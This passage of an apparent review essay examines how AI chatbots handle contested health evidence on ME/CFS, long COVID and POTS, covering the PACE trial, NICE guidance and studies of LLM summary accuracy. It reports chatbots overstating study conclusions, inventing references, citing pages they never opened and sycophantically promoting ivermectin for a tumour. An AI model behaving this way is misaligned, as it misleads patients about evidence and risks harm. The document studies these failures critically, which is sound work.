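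Three of the trial's investigators, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They write that independent committees approved the changes to the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data. They consider the original recovery thresholds too strict and point out that graded exercise and CBT did better under either definition. They also object to the critics' statistics. Researchers who make several comparisons have to set a stricter standard for each one, because every extra comparison is another chance of a fluke. Wilshire and colleagues allowed for the six comparisons in the original plan, and the advantage of graded exercise over medical care alone just missed the standard. Sharpe and colleagues think Wilshire's group should have allowed for two, in which case the result would have met the standard.

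The more important disagreement is about whether patients really got better. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, and the main results came from their own ratings. Sharpe and colleagues' best argument is that patients found adaptive pacing at least as credible as the other therapies beforehand, yet it did worse, so expectation alone can't explain the results. Wilshire and colleagues answer that patients given graded exercise or CBT were told in their manuals, during treatment, that these therapies were effective, while the pacing group got no such message. The objective measures support the critics. After a year, the exercise group could walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than patients given medical care alone, but they were no fitter and had lost just as many days of work. Serious adverse events were also more common with graded exercise (8% against 4%).

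PACE therefore supports a small average benefit, as rated by patients, for people whose main symptom was fatigue. It doesn't show that a patient with PEM can safely follow the programme.

In 2021 NICE recommended against offering people with ME/CFS any programme that increases activity in fixed steps or is based on the theory that lost fitness keeps the illness going. NICE's *Rationale and impact* cites harms that patients described in qualitative studies, and the committee's experience of what happens when people exceed their limits. NICE still allows a personalised exercise programme for patients who want one, overseen by a physiotherapist with expertise in ME/CFS. It also made post-exertional malaise (PEM) one of four symptoms required for a diagnosis.

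Supporters of graded exercise did not accept this. *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws in CBT*, a 2022 paper that defends the guideline, describes an article in *The Lancet* in which researchers from Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands called the guideline "more ideology than science" and argued that the evidence for both therapies had grown since the previous version in 2007. Sharpe and colleagues make a similar case, citing earlier and later trials and several reviews that agree with PACE. They suggest that patients who report harm in surveys may differ from those in trials, or may have had therapists who increased their activity too quickly.

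Another group of supporters, White and colleagues, listed eight anomalies in how NICE handled the evidence and pointed to three newer reviews. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, a critical 2025 paper, replies that one of the three is about pacing. Another of the reviews rated the strength of the evidence for graded exercise and CBT as low and found too little evidence on patients diagnosed under current definitions. For someone with PEM, this lack of evidence is a bigger problem than any problem with PACE's statistics, because more trials of the same kind would not fix it.

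Some clinicians now distinguish rehabilitation from graded exercise. *Rehabilitation is Not the Enemy* (2026) describes rehabilitation as broad help with daily life, including pacing, sleep, pain and symptoms on standing, and takes no position on the trials.

### Why the larger body of papers tends to win

Research on exercise for long COVID has a similar gap. *Candidate treatments for long COVID*, a review from February 2026, counts 16 randomised trials of exercise training and concludes that it can improve fatigue, quality of life and mental health. The review describes PEM as a possible major barrier, but also calls exercise generally safe. Another 2026 review, *Effects of Exercise-Based Pulmonary Rehabilitation in Patients with Long COVID*, found that only two of its studies used a questionnaire with questions about PEM.

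Some trials leave out the patients most at risk. *Post-Hospitalisation COVID-19 Rehabilitation (PHOSP-R)*, a 2025 trial of exercise-based rehabilitation, excluded people with POTS and those whose PEM was severe enough to confine them to bed. Other studies may miss harm because of when they measure it. *Evaluating the feasibility and preliminary effects of a group-based telerehabilitation program*, a small 2026 trial, asked participants how hard each session felt. The paper acknowledges that this can't detect symptoms that worsen hours or days later.

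Suppose the woman's search finds twelve exercise trials for the AI system to summarise. Nine did not require participants to have PEM, and all nine reported that exercise helped. The other three enrolled only people with PEM. Two of those found no benefit, and one found that participants got worse.

She would learn from a summary based on a count of papers that nine of the twelve trials, or 75%, found a benefit. If the summary covered only patients like her, she would learn that none of the three relevant trials found a benefit and one found harm. Both summaries are accurate, but they would probably lead her to opposite decisions.

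Averaging the results would not solve the problem, because an average can hide harm. If exercise improved fatigue by 6 points in nine of twelve trials, made no difference in two and worsened it by 6 points in one, the average would still be a 4-point improvement. Exercise could also have harmed some people in the nine positive trials. In a trial of 100 people, if 80 without post-exertional malaise (PEM) improved by 10 points and 20 with PEM got worse by 5, the average would be a 7-point improvement.

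The narrower answer rests on only three trials, so it is fair to conclude that the evidence for people with PEM is thin and leans against exercise. A system that also matched the woman's age, sex and other diagnoses might find no trials at all.

Some research suggests that models favor the answer that more documents support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions that each had two correct answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the imbalance grew, standard methods performed up to 8% worse because the models more often left out the answer supported by only one document.

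Models also have trouble when the right conclusion differs from what the individual papers report. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the findings. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. It agreed with them 92% of the time when every study individually supported their conclusion, but 41% when none did. These models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may be better at judging weak studies.

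A count of papers can also include the same patients many times. According to Wilshire and colleagues, the PACE investigators published more than ten papers from their one trial. A system that treats each abstract as separate evidence could count the same 641 people repeatedly, and reviews that include PACE would add to the total. Papers criticising the trial are in PubMed too, so the bias favours whichever side publishes more, which may not be the side that supports exercise.

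Patients saw something like this when they tried Duvall's chatbot. In *ME/CFS Research Chatbot*, a thread on Science for ME, Dolphin passed on the launch notice and other members posted their results. Asked whether exercise was safe, the chatbot replied that it could improve fatigue, function and sleep, and that NICE did not recommend graded exercise. It added that some studies suggested exercise might work better than adaptive pacing. That comparison almost certainly comes from the PACE trial, for which the researchers created adaptive pacing therapy.

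The chatbot did worse on the Lightning Process, a three-day training programme that NICE says clinicians should not offer. NICE was concerned about secrecy and about reports that the programme encourages people to push through their symptoms. The chatbot called the programme effective for mildly or moderately affected adolescents and did not mention NICE. Google's AI search, which can draw on guidelines and charities' websites, gave NICE's advice. Duvall limited the chatbot to published research to keep out unreliable sources, but this also excluded NICE's advice, the most useful source in this case.

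AI systems for doctors may have the same problem. Jennifer Curtin, RTHM's co-founder, said on The POTScast's *New (free) AI intelligence platform for patients with Dr. Jen Curtin* (2025) that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, had recommended graded exercise and CBT for ME/CFS when she used it. She attributed this to the large number of papers on those therapies. This is one anecdote from someone promoting a different tool, but it fits the other evidence.

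### Fitting the answer to the patient

A system with the woman's records could in principle find the trials that apply to her. RTHM's assistant collects a user's records, symptoms, diagnoses and ratings of past treatments. It then writes a "roadmap" that briefly summarizes the case and lists treatments to look into and tests to consider, such as a standing test for someone with symptoms of POTS. The user can ask questions about any of it.

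The records help only if they contain the right information. If no doctor noted the woman's delayed crashes, her file may show only fatigue and normal test results, and the assistant could match her to the nine trials that did not require PEM. Asking her about crashes would help more than importing another decade of blood tests.

Jill Brook, who hosts The POTScast and has POTS, compared RTHM's assistant with ChatGPT Pro after an unusual blood test result. She suggested a possible cause to both. RTHM's assistant agreed and based its advice on that cause, while ChatGPT replied that the sample was probably faulty, even after she explained that she had watched the blood being drawn. Brook thinks RTHM's assistant did better because it had her history. She may be right, but chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and she didn't mention repeating the test, so it's unclear from her account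 which answer was correct.

RTHM also collects users' reports of how treatments worked for them. Someone with POTS, MCAS and a connective tissue disorder called hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome can look up how others with all three did on ivabradine. Curtin acknowledges that every added filter leaves fewer people. Like patients' success stories, the reports also lack a comparison group.

### Why a plausible mechanism is not evidence

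Even when there are few trials, a chatbot can explain why a treatment ought to work. Another Science for ME thread, *Can Large Language Models like ChatGPT be used to produce useful information?*, shows that these explanations are easy to produce. A member used a website to pick ten human genes at random, told ChatGPT that they came from a study of ME/CFS, and asked for a hypothesis involving PEM and how the body processes fats.

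ChatGPT produced six hypotheses, with references, and combined them into a theory in which several faults together leave patients short of energy after exertion. It suggested a role for a gene on the Y chromosome, which most people with ME/CFS don't have because most are women. The test dates from about August 2025, and the member didn't name the version of ChatGPT. The member had misled it about where the genes came from, so inventing hypotheses was a reasonable response. But a patient who read them could not have known that the genes were picked at random. As the member noted, almost everything in the body is connected to many other things, so connections are easy to find.

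A treatment based on a mechanism has to meet four conditions. The proposed fault has to exist in this patient, it has to cause the symptoms, the drug has to correct it enough to matter, and the benefit has to outweigh any harm. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 6% of the time. Those odds are invented, but they show how a treatment can seem convincing at every step and still be unlikely to work.

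In the RECOVER trial, for example, ivabradine slowed the heart, as its mechanism predicts, but did not clearly improve symptoms. Researchers have proposed that low-dose naltrexone calms inflammation in the brain, but Reid (2026), in *MEA Research*, reports that it did no better than placebo in a Canadian trial of people with post-COVID fatigue syndrome. Graded exercise also rests on a plausible mechanism, since inactivity reduces fitness. Patients who reject that theory have the same reason to be careful with theories they prefer.

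Curtin and Brook worry that trials can miss treatments that help only some patients. If a drug greatly helps one person in ten, the average result may look no better than placebo. This is a good reason to study who responds, but it doesn't show that any particular failed drug helps some patients. Curtin says that when a user does well on a medicine, RTHM's assistant may suggest discussing a higher dose and that the drug's target is causing the person's post-exertional malaise (PEM). The improvement could have other causes, including chance, so the claim about what causes the PEM needs a proper test.

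### Remedies and their limits

RTHM reduces the influence of sheer volume mainly by hand-picking its papers. Its collection has about 900, far fewer than Duvall's 7,000, and staff keep adding new ones. This makes the answers depend on the staff's judgement. If they are convinced that graded exercise is harmful, they might leave out a sound trial that found a benefit, and a user who reads only the answer would not notice. Curtin also told The Sick Times that the underlying general AI models learned from a huge amount of data that could include small or flawed studies, which selecting papers afterwards can't undo.

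RTHM also gives its assistant fixed rules, such as the one against graded exercise for suspected PEM. The assistant also advises users to get screened for PEM before they try any exercise-based therapy, which matters because the rule doesn't protect people whose PEM nobody has suspected. Fixed rules suit serious, known dangers, but someone has to write one for each danger and revise it when the evidence changes. They can also conflict with other advice, such as the exercise that doctors often recommend for POTS.

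Labels can help keep different kinds of evidence apart. In late 2025 RTHM was experimenting with vetted social media posts about treatments, which it planned to show in a separate, clearly marked tab. Users would then know they were reading patients' stories and not trial results. But the stories would still come from people who chose to post, and a vivid account of recovery may be more persuasive than a table of averages, even when it is clearly labeled.

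Having the AI system read full papers would help with the woman's question more than any other change, because the methods section normally states who could take part, including exclusions such as PHOSP-R's. But many papers are behind paywalls, and Polzak and colleagues found that models became less accurate as they were given more text. Safety information would often still be missing, since Van Rhijn-Brouwer and colleagues found that trials of biomedical treatments for long COVID and ME/CFS rarely evaluate safety adequately.

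Polzak and colleagues told models to be more critical, instructing them to summarise each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence. The models still gave too much weight to weak studies.

### Who decides which studies count

All of these systems depend on someone deciding what counts as evidence. Duvall included every abstract that used the right terms, which gives the most influence to whoever publishes most. RTHM, which sells some of the treatments its assistant may suggest, has its own staff decide. NICE's committee considered patients' accounts of harm alongside the trials, while the PACE investigators give more weight to randomised trials that agree with one another.

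Tests of AI have the same problem, because someone has to decide which answers are correct. A member of Science for ME pointed out that a tester who favours psychological explanations of ME/CFS could mark answers based on them as correct. Polzak and colleagues took their correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which is sensible for most of medicine. But Sharpe and colleagues cite a 2017 Cochrane review in support of exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome. A test that included this review could mark a model right for recommending exercise and wrong for following NICE guidance.

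For exercise and PEM, RTHM's rule is the safer choice. If it is wrong, some patients will miss a modest benefit, at least until a specialist physiotherapist can assess them, whereas a mistake by a system without the rule could cause a relapse that lasts for months. This argument applies only to what the assistant recommends. The assistant should still tell the woman who asked about exercise that NICE advises against fixed increases for people with ME/CFS, that the PACE investigators still defend them, and that most of the trials in favour did not require participants to have PEM.

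## Tests of the accuracy of AI answers and summaries

In the simplest tests of accuracy, which don't involve patients, researchers give an AI model papers to summarise or questions to answer, then compare its output with the papers or ask doctors to rate it. Very few of these tests seem to cover treatment advice for long COVID, POTS or ME/CFS, so the figures come almost entirely from other illnesses and from science in general. Many of the figures are also for models that companies have since replaced.

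### Summaries of single papers

An AI summary can get every number right and still make a study sound more conclusive than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening. In a summary of the ivabradine trial that 28 women with POTS completed, these might look like this:

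- The summary describes the participants as a whole category of people ("people with POTS benefit from ivabradine").
- It changes the past tense to the present ("ivabradine slows the heart" for "ivabradine slowed the heart").
- It turns a finding into a recommendation ("people with POTS should try ivabradine").

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusion was true, only whether the source text had stopped short of it.

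The models differed widely. The table covers 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion. Each model summarized all 100, and its figure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus those 20.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
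| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested that explanation. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat apps don't let users change that setting.

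Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. They describe this as nearly five times more likely, but odds are not the same as probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad generalisation, about 68% of the AI summaries would have, a little more than twice as many. The comparison used only GPT-4 models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

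Some broadening will mislead few people, such as a summary that says coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the paper said it "did not". In a more serious case, an abstract concluded that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people, whether or not they also took metformin or insulin, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. Someone with POTS would not learn from a summary like that what the dose was, how long the trial lasted or whether anyone like her took part.

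More recent models make few outright errors about a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not invent or distort anything in 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer. Smaller models misread some specialised methods. The two larger models left out some information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most.

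Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had a less reassuring result with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models summarized 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions to use only the trial record. One person scored 51 of the outputs from 1 (a clear fault) to 3 (no fault). The outputs averaged 2.29 for numerical accuracy but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, which means at least 45% got the lowest score on that measure. Giving the models related PubMed papers as background raised an automated faithfulness score by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain that was statistically significant but probably too small for a reader to notice.

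These results differ partly because researchers count errors differently. One rater might count a stock phrase about a drug "offering hope" as an unsupported claim, while another might consider it padding. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low figure, from a study of clinical summaries that Williams also cites, is a rate per sentence. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 20-sentence summary would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. Clinicians in that study judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

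In *Pulmonary and Immune Dysfunction in Pediatric Long COVID*, Var, Maeser and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to summarise studies of children with long COVID published between January 2022 and January 2025. They gave it the full papers and compared its summaries with the papers' results sections before using them in a review. They conclude that the model can save time if people check its work rigorously. The study demonstrates this method more than it measures accuracy, and its 24 authors could share the checking, which is help a patient doesn't have.

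### Reports that combine many papers

Patients who ask whether a treatment works usually need an answer that draws on several studies. Many chatbots that use retrieval can now write such an answer as a long report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven of these systems in October 2026, including current ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper calls a conclusion "smoothed" if it has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they justify as a whole. For example, "ivabradine improves POTS" would be a smoothed claim if the report cited both the small trials that favoured the drug and the large RECOVER trial, in which symptoms improved about as much on placebo.

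Their automated test works like this:

1. It picks out the main conclusions of a report.
2. One AI agent searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. The system groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point sit side by side.
4. An automated judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

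They ran it on 868 reports, using four sets of questions. The ranges show the lowest and highest result across those sets.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The two other systems, both open research tools, scored 3 or more on 55–73% of their conclusions. The questions were not specifically medical, and an automated judge can make mistakes. But this is the closest thing to a repeat of Peters and Chin-Yee's test on current models, and it shows that they still overstate conclusions.

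Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but in the newer test, Claude models overstated their conclusions about twice as often as OpenAI's. The studies measured different things, so this doesn't prove that Claude got worse. Even so, advice to trust a particular brand can become outdated within eighteen months.

Gemini Deep Research cited two to five times as many documents as OpenAI's systems and wrote the longest reports, but it also overstated the most. Within each system, reports with more sources did not overstate more than those with fewer, so the difference between systems probably comes from how each one writes.

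Cancer researchers found a similar gap between reading papers and combining them. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes models that were accurate at extracting data from trials and spotting errors. When researchers asked the models to predict an update to a lymphoma guideline before its publication, their predictions matched only 36.7% to 40% of it, even though the trial data were already public. Some of the mismatches may reflect the committee's judgement rather than the models' mistakes. But patients with a complex illness often want AI to make this kind of recommendation from a group of trials.

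### Invented references

In its early days, ChatGPT often cited papers that did not exist. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, a 2023 study, reports that the chatbot invented 47% of its medical references and that 93% were wrong in some way. Earlier research found errors in 4% to 48% of human authors' citations in peer-reviewed papers, but the cited papers usually existed.

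Newer models can still invent references when they don't search the web. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea to the three chatbots in December 2025. After each answer, they asked the chatbot for full citations of its sources, then looked up all 298 references. Depending on the question, the share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, and one of its other six answers included an invented reference.

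The researchers' method probably raised these rates. A model working without retrieval has no list of documents to report, so asking which sources it used prompts it to reconstruct one from memory. The finding is still useful to patients, who may ask a chatbot the same question.

Advice can be accurate even when its references are false. A dermatologist who did not know which chatbot had written each answer gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek average accuracy scores of 4.35 and 4.40 out of 5. Claude, which usually declined to name sources, scored 3.90.

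A web search should make invented citations rarer, because the system can copy links from its results. But the linked page may not support the claim beside it, and the model may not have read it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on short extracts in the search results. An extract from a long COVID trial might give the average improvement but omit that the trial excluded people with severe PEM. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that working through the full documents can reduce smoothing.

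### Answers to patients' questions

In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that an answer could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

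The researchers deliberately wrote questions that pushed the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the figures. They ran the test in February 2025. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, the models included ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, and Grok 2, from 2024. The overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot would answer an ordinary question today.

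Open-ended questions, which asked for a list of suggestions, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A patient who asks "What can I try for POTS?" is asking an open-ended question. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which have large bodies of good research, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

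Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* used more natural questions. In a competition, 34 staff and students submitted 212 questions about real or imagined health problems, with the answers from a chatbot of their choice. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. Answers on internal medicine, neurology and dermatology scored worst, which is discouraging for people with POTS, whose illness involves the nervous system. The figure has two weaknesses. The organisers gave prizes for the most accurate answers and for the most harmful one, so people had reasons to submit unusually good or bad answers. The four models (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B) were also old by the time the researchers presented the results in June 2026.

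An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show how dangerous the wrong answers are. Uçar and colleagues cite a test by Draelos and colleagues in which 21.6% of Claude's answers were problematic but only 5% were unsafe, compared with 43.2% and 13% of Llama's. An omission can be as dangerous as a false statement. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, describes chatbots that left out emergency precautions about miscarriage and, without considering the patient's history, suggested that heartburn was probably harmless.

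Current models seem to make fewer clear mistakes on straightforward subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a test on a common wrist injury, in which eight of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement and none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produced four of the eight, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity produced none. However, each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so one that makes a mistake in 10% of its answers on average would still have about a 31% chance of making none in the test.

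#### How a rating study works

Dozens of studies ask experts to rate chatbots' answers to common questions about an illness. A good recent example concerns irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which, like long COVID and ME/CFS, has no laboratory test that confirms it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, carried it out in July 2026:

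1. They collected 50 popular searches about IBS from Google Trends, and gastroenterologists turned these into 12 questions.
2. They entered each question once, in a new chat, into the free versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave them 60 answers.
3. Two gastroenterologists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They used four standard checklists for health information.
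4. Software estimated how difficult each answer was to read.

The 60 chatbot answers could accurately be called good, mediocre or poor, depending on the measure. All five chatbots had a typical score of 4 out of 5 ("good") for overall quality. On DISCERN, a checklist for treatment information, the best two scored 48 out of 80 ("fair"). On a third measure, a checklist for a named author, sources, a date and any conflicts of interest, the typical score was 0 or 1 out of 4. None of the chatbots met the target of a sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of an 11- or 12-year-old.

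None of the four checklists counts false statements. Two of them give credit for features such as completeness and clear presentation, so a well-organised answer with a wrong dose could still score well. Liang and colleagues also gave the chatbots no age, medical history or current treatment, so the study could not test whether a chatbot would notice a dangerous combination of drugs or illnesses. For example, propranolol can narrow the airways, so someone with POTS and asthma who asks about it needs a warning. Asking about the drug without mentioning asthma doesn't test whether a chatbot would give that warning.

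The researchers also asked each question only once, so they could not measure the variation between runs that Yun and colleagues had found. They never followed up on an answer, whereas patients often go back and forth with a chatbot for an hour, adding details as they remember them.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025 in which people rated AI answers. Panels usually had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and many used scoring rules written by the studies' own researchers. A panel of cardiologists could rate an answer on exercise for POTS highly without noticing that it omitted PEM.

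### Diagnosis, treatment and agreement with the user

For *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler chose 12 real medical conversations from a collection of 47,000 that the newspaper had compiled, and asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to grade ChatGPT's answers. The conversations dated from June 2024 to July 2025. Wachter gave an average score of 6.5 out of 10. Four answers got a 10, including one on an uncommon liver problem ("I would have gotten this wrong," he said), and four failed.

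The best answers usually followed detailed questions. One user with a cough described how it had started, how much it hurt and what kind of advice would help, and ChatGPT listed likely causes and warning signs to watch for. The answer got a 10. Another user wrote only that a friend had fainted and had pain in the upper abdomen. ChatGPT listed possible causes and told the friend to seek medical attention immediately, but didn't ask how the friend was feeling or whether they had really lost consciousness. Wachter gave it a 6. The same lack of follow-up questions would be a problem for someone who might have POTS, because a doctor would want to know whether the person had just stood up.

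Answers about treatment were a weak point. A user asked ChatGPT to explain to a man with a testicular tumour why ivermectin and fenbendazole, two drugs for parasites, might help. Wachter gave the answer a 1. It was a joking message that promoted both drugs and suggested finding an open-minded doctor, but it didn't mention that standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers.

Fowler repeated some of the questions on the latest ChatGPT in mid-November 2025. The score for the answer about fainting rose from 6 to 7 because it now recommended going straight to an emergency room, but ChatGPT still didn't ask for more details. The score for the answer about the tumour rose from 1 to 3. That answer now warned that there was little human evidence for the two drugs, but still didn't mention the standard cure. Those versions are now a year old, and OpenAI said at the time that its newer models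 were better at asking follow-up questions.

Wachter blamed the tumour answer partly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. That is plausible, but ChatGPT may simply have been following instructions, since the user had explicitly asked for a case in favour of the drugs. In another conversation, it repeatedly refused to accept a user's theory about the coronavirus vaccine. A dozen hand-picked conversations can't show how often ChatGPT goes along with users or resists them. Yun and colleagues provide better evidence. In their scripted conversations, the models' conclusions shifted somewhat with the slant of the question.

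Sycophancy could be especially hard to notice in a contested illness. If a patient believes that mast cells explain all the symptoms and a doctor believes that anxiety does, the same chatbot could leave both feeling vindicated.

In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, August 2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that AI has become very good at diagnosis but that doctors are still better at weighing treatments. Wachter's grades and the results on the lymphoma guideline fit this view, although neither compared diagnosis and treatment directly on the same patients.

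There are good reasons to expect this gap between diagnosis and treatment. Diagnosis from a full description is largely pattern matching, and a test can often confirm the answer or rule it out. For POTS, a ten-minute standing test will usually show whether the suggested diagnosis was right. Choosing between ivabradine, propranolol and more salt means weighing uncertain benefits against the patient's blood pressure, other illnesses, other drugs and willingness to put up with side effects. It may take months to see whether the patient improves, and any improvement might have happened without the treatment. The scoring may also account for part of the measured gap, because experts agree less about the best treatment than about the diagnosis, so even a perfect model would match their answers less often.

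### Scoring answers when experts disagree

It is usually easy to decide which answer is right for a wrist injury, but for ME/CFS it depends on who is marking and when. *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, a review of the illness's biology, recounts that NICE recommended graded exercise therapy in 2007 and removed it from its guideline in October 2021. Marked against the guideline, an AI answer recommending the therapy would have been right before that change and wrong after it. The article by White and colleagues that disputed the new guideline had 51 authors, according to *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*. A panel drawn from those authors would probably mark the same answer very differently from a panel drawn from NICE's committee.

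Markers also have to decide how much weight to give patient surveys, which include reports of getting worse after graded exercise. *Complementary Health Approach Use Among Adults Reporting a Clinician Diagnosis*, an October 2026 study of people with chronic fatigue syndrome, notes that these surveys are not randomised comparisons. An answer that took the surveys seriously would lose marks under scoring rules that give credit only for randomised trials, and one that pointed out their limits would lose marks under rules that treat the surveys as proof of harm.

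An official answer key can be doubtful. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, a test on German medical exam questions, includes a case of morning stiffness and enlarged finger joints without redness or swelling. The key gave rheumatoid arthritis, but DeepSeek and ChatGPT both answered arthrosis (wear of the joints), which was not among the options. They may have been right about the patient, because enlarged joints at the ends of the fingers are more typical of arthrosis. The chatbots also gave different explanations of how the painkiller metamizole destroys white blood cells. The medical literature is inconsistent on this question, so marking one explanation wrong would have hidden a real disagreement.

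One way to test AI answers is to score them against a consensus document that experts have negotiated. Some developers of long COVID chatbots already use such documents as sources. The system in *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) includes eight consensus documents, divided into 395 passages, and retrieves the 25 passages closest to the question. *Demo* (2025) presents Guide-RAG, a long COVID system that also depends on a carefully chosen set of sources. Choosing sources carefully stops a large number of weak papers from crowding out a guideline. But a high score against a consensus shows only that the system follows the consensus, which may be wrong or change.

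Other tests do not need an agreed answer. Peters and Chin-Yee, and Singha Roy and colleagues, compared AI output with its sources, which works just as well for a disputed treatment. However, a faithful summary of a flawed trial would still get full marks. Researchers could measure sycophancy similarly by simulating one user who favours graded exercise and another who opposes it, then checking whether the AI gives them different evidence. They would not have to decide which user was right, but a model that gave both the same bad answer would pass.

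Testers could also grade the parts of an answer that nobody disputes. An answer about ivabradine for someone who developed POTS after COVID-19 should include the RECOVER trial's results for both heart rate and symptoms. An answer about exercise should include a question about delayed crashes before any suggested programme. Doctors who disagree about what the patient should do next could probably still agree on a list like that.

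## Experiments with people using chatbots

Patients rarely describe a case to a chatbot as clearly and completely as a researcher would. Several groups have run experiments in which people talk to the chatbot themselves. The best-known experiment, from Oxford, used invented illnesses. Others enrolled people with real symptoms or appointments, but none seems to have tested whether people with long COVID or POTS do better with AI than without it.

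### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people work out what is wrong and where to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February. The experiment went like this:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each one they agreed on the best of five options, from self-care to an ambulance.
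2. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.
3. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's.
4. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose where to seek care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each person did this for up to two scenarios, which produced 600 answers per group.

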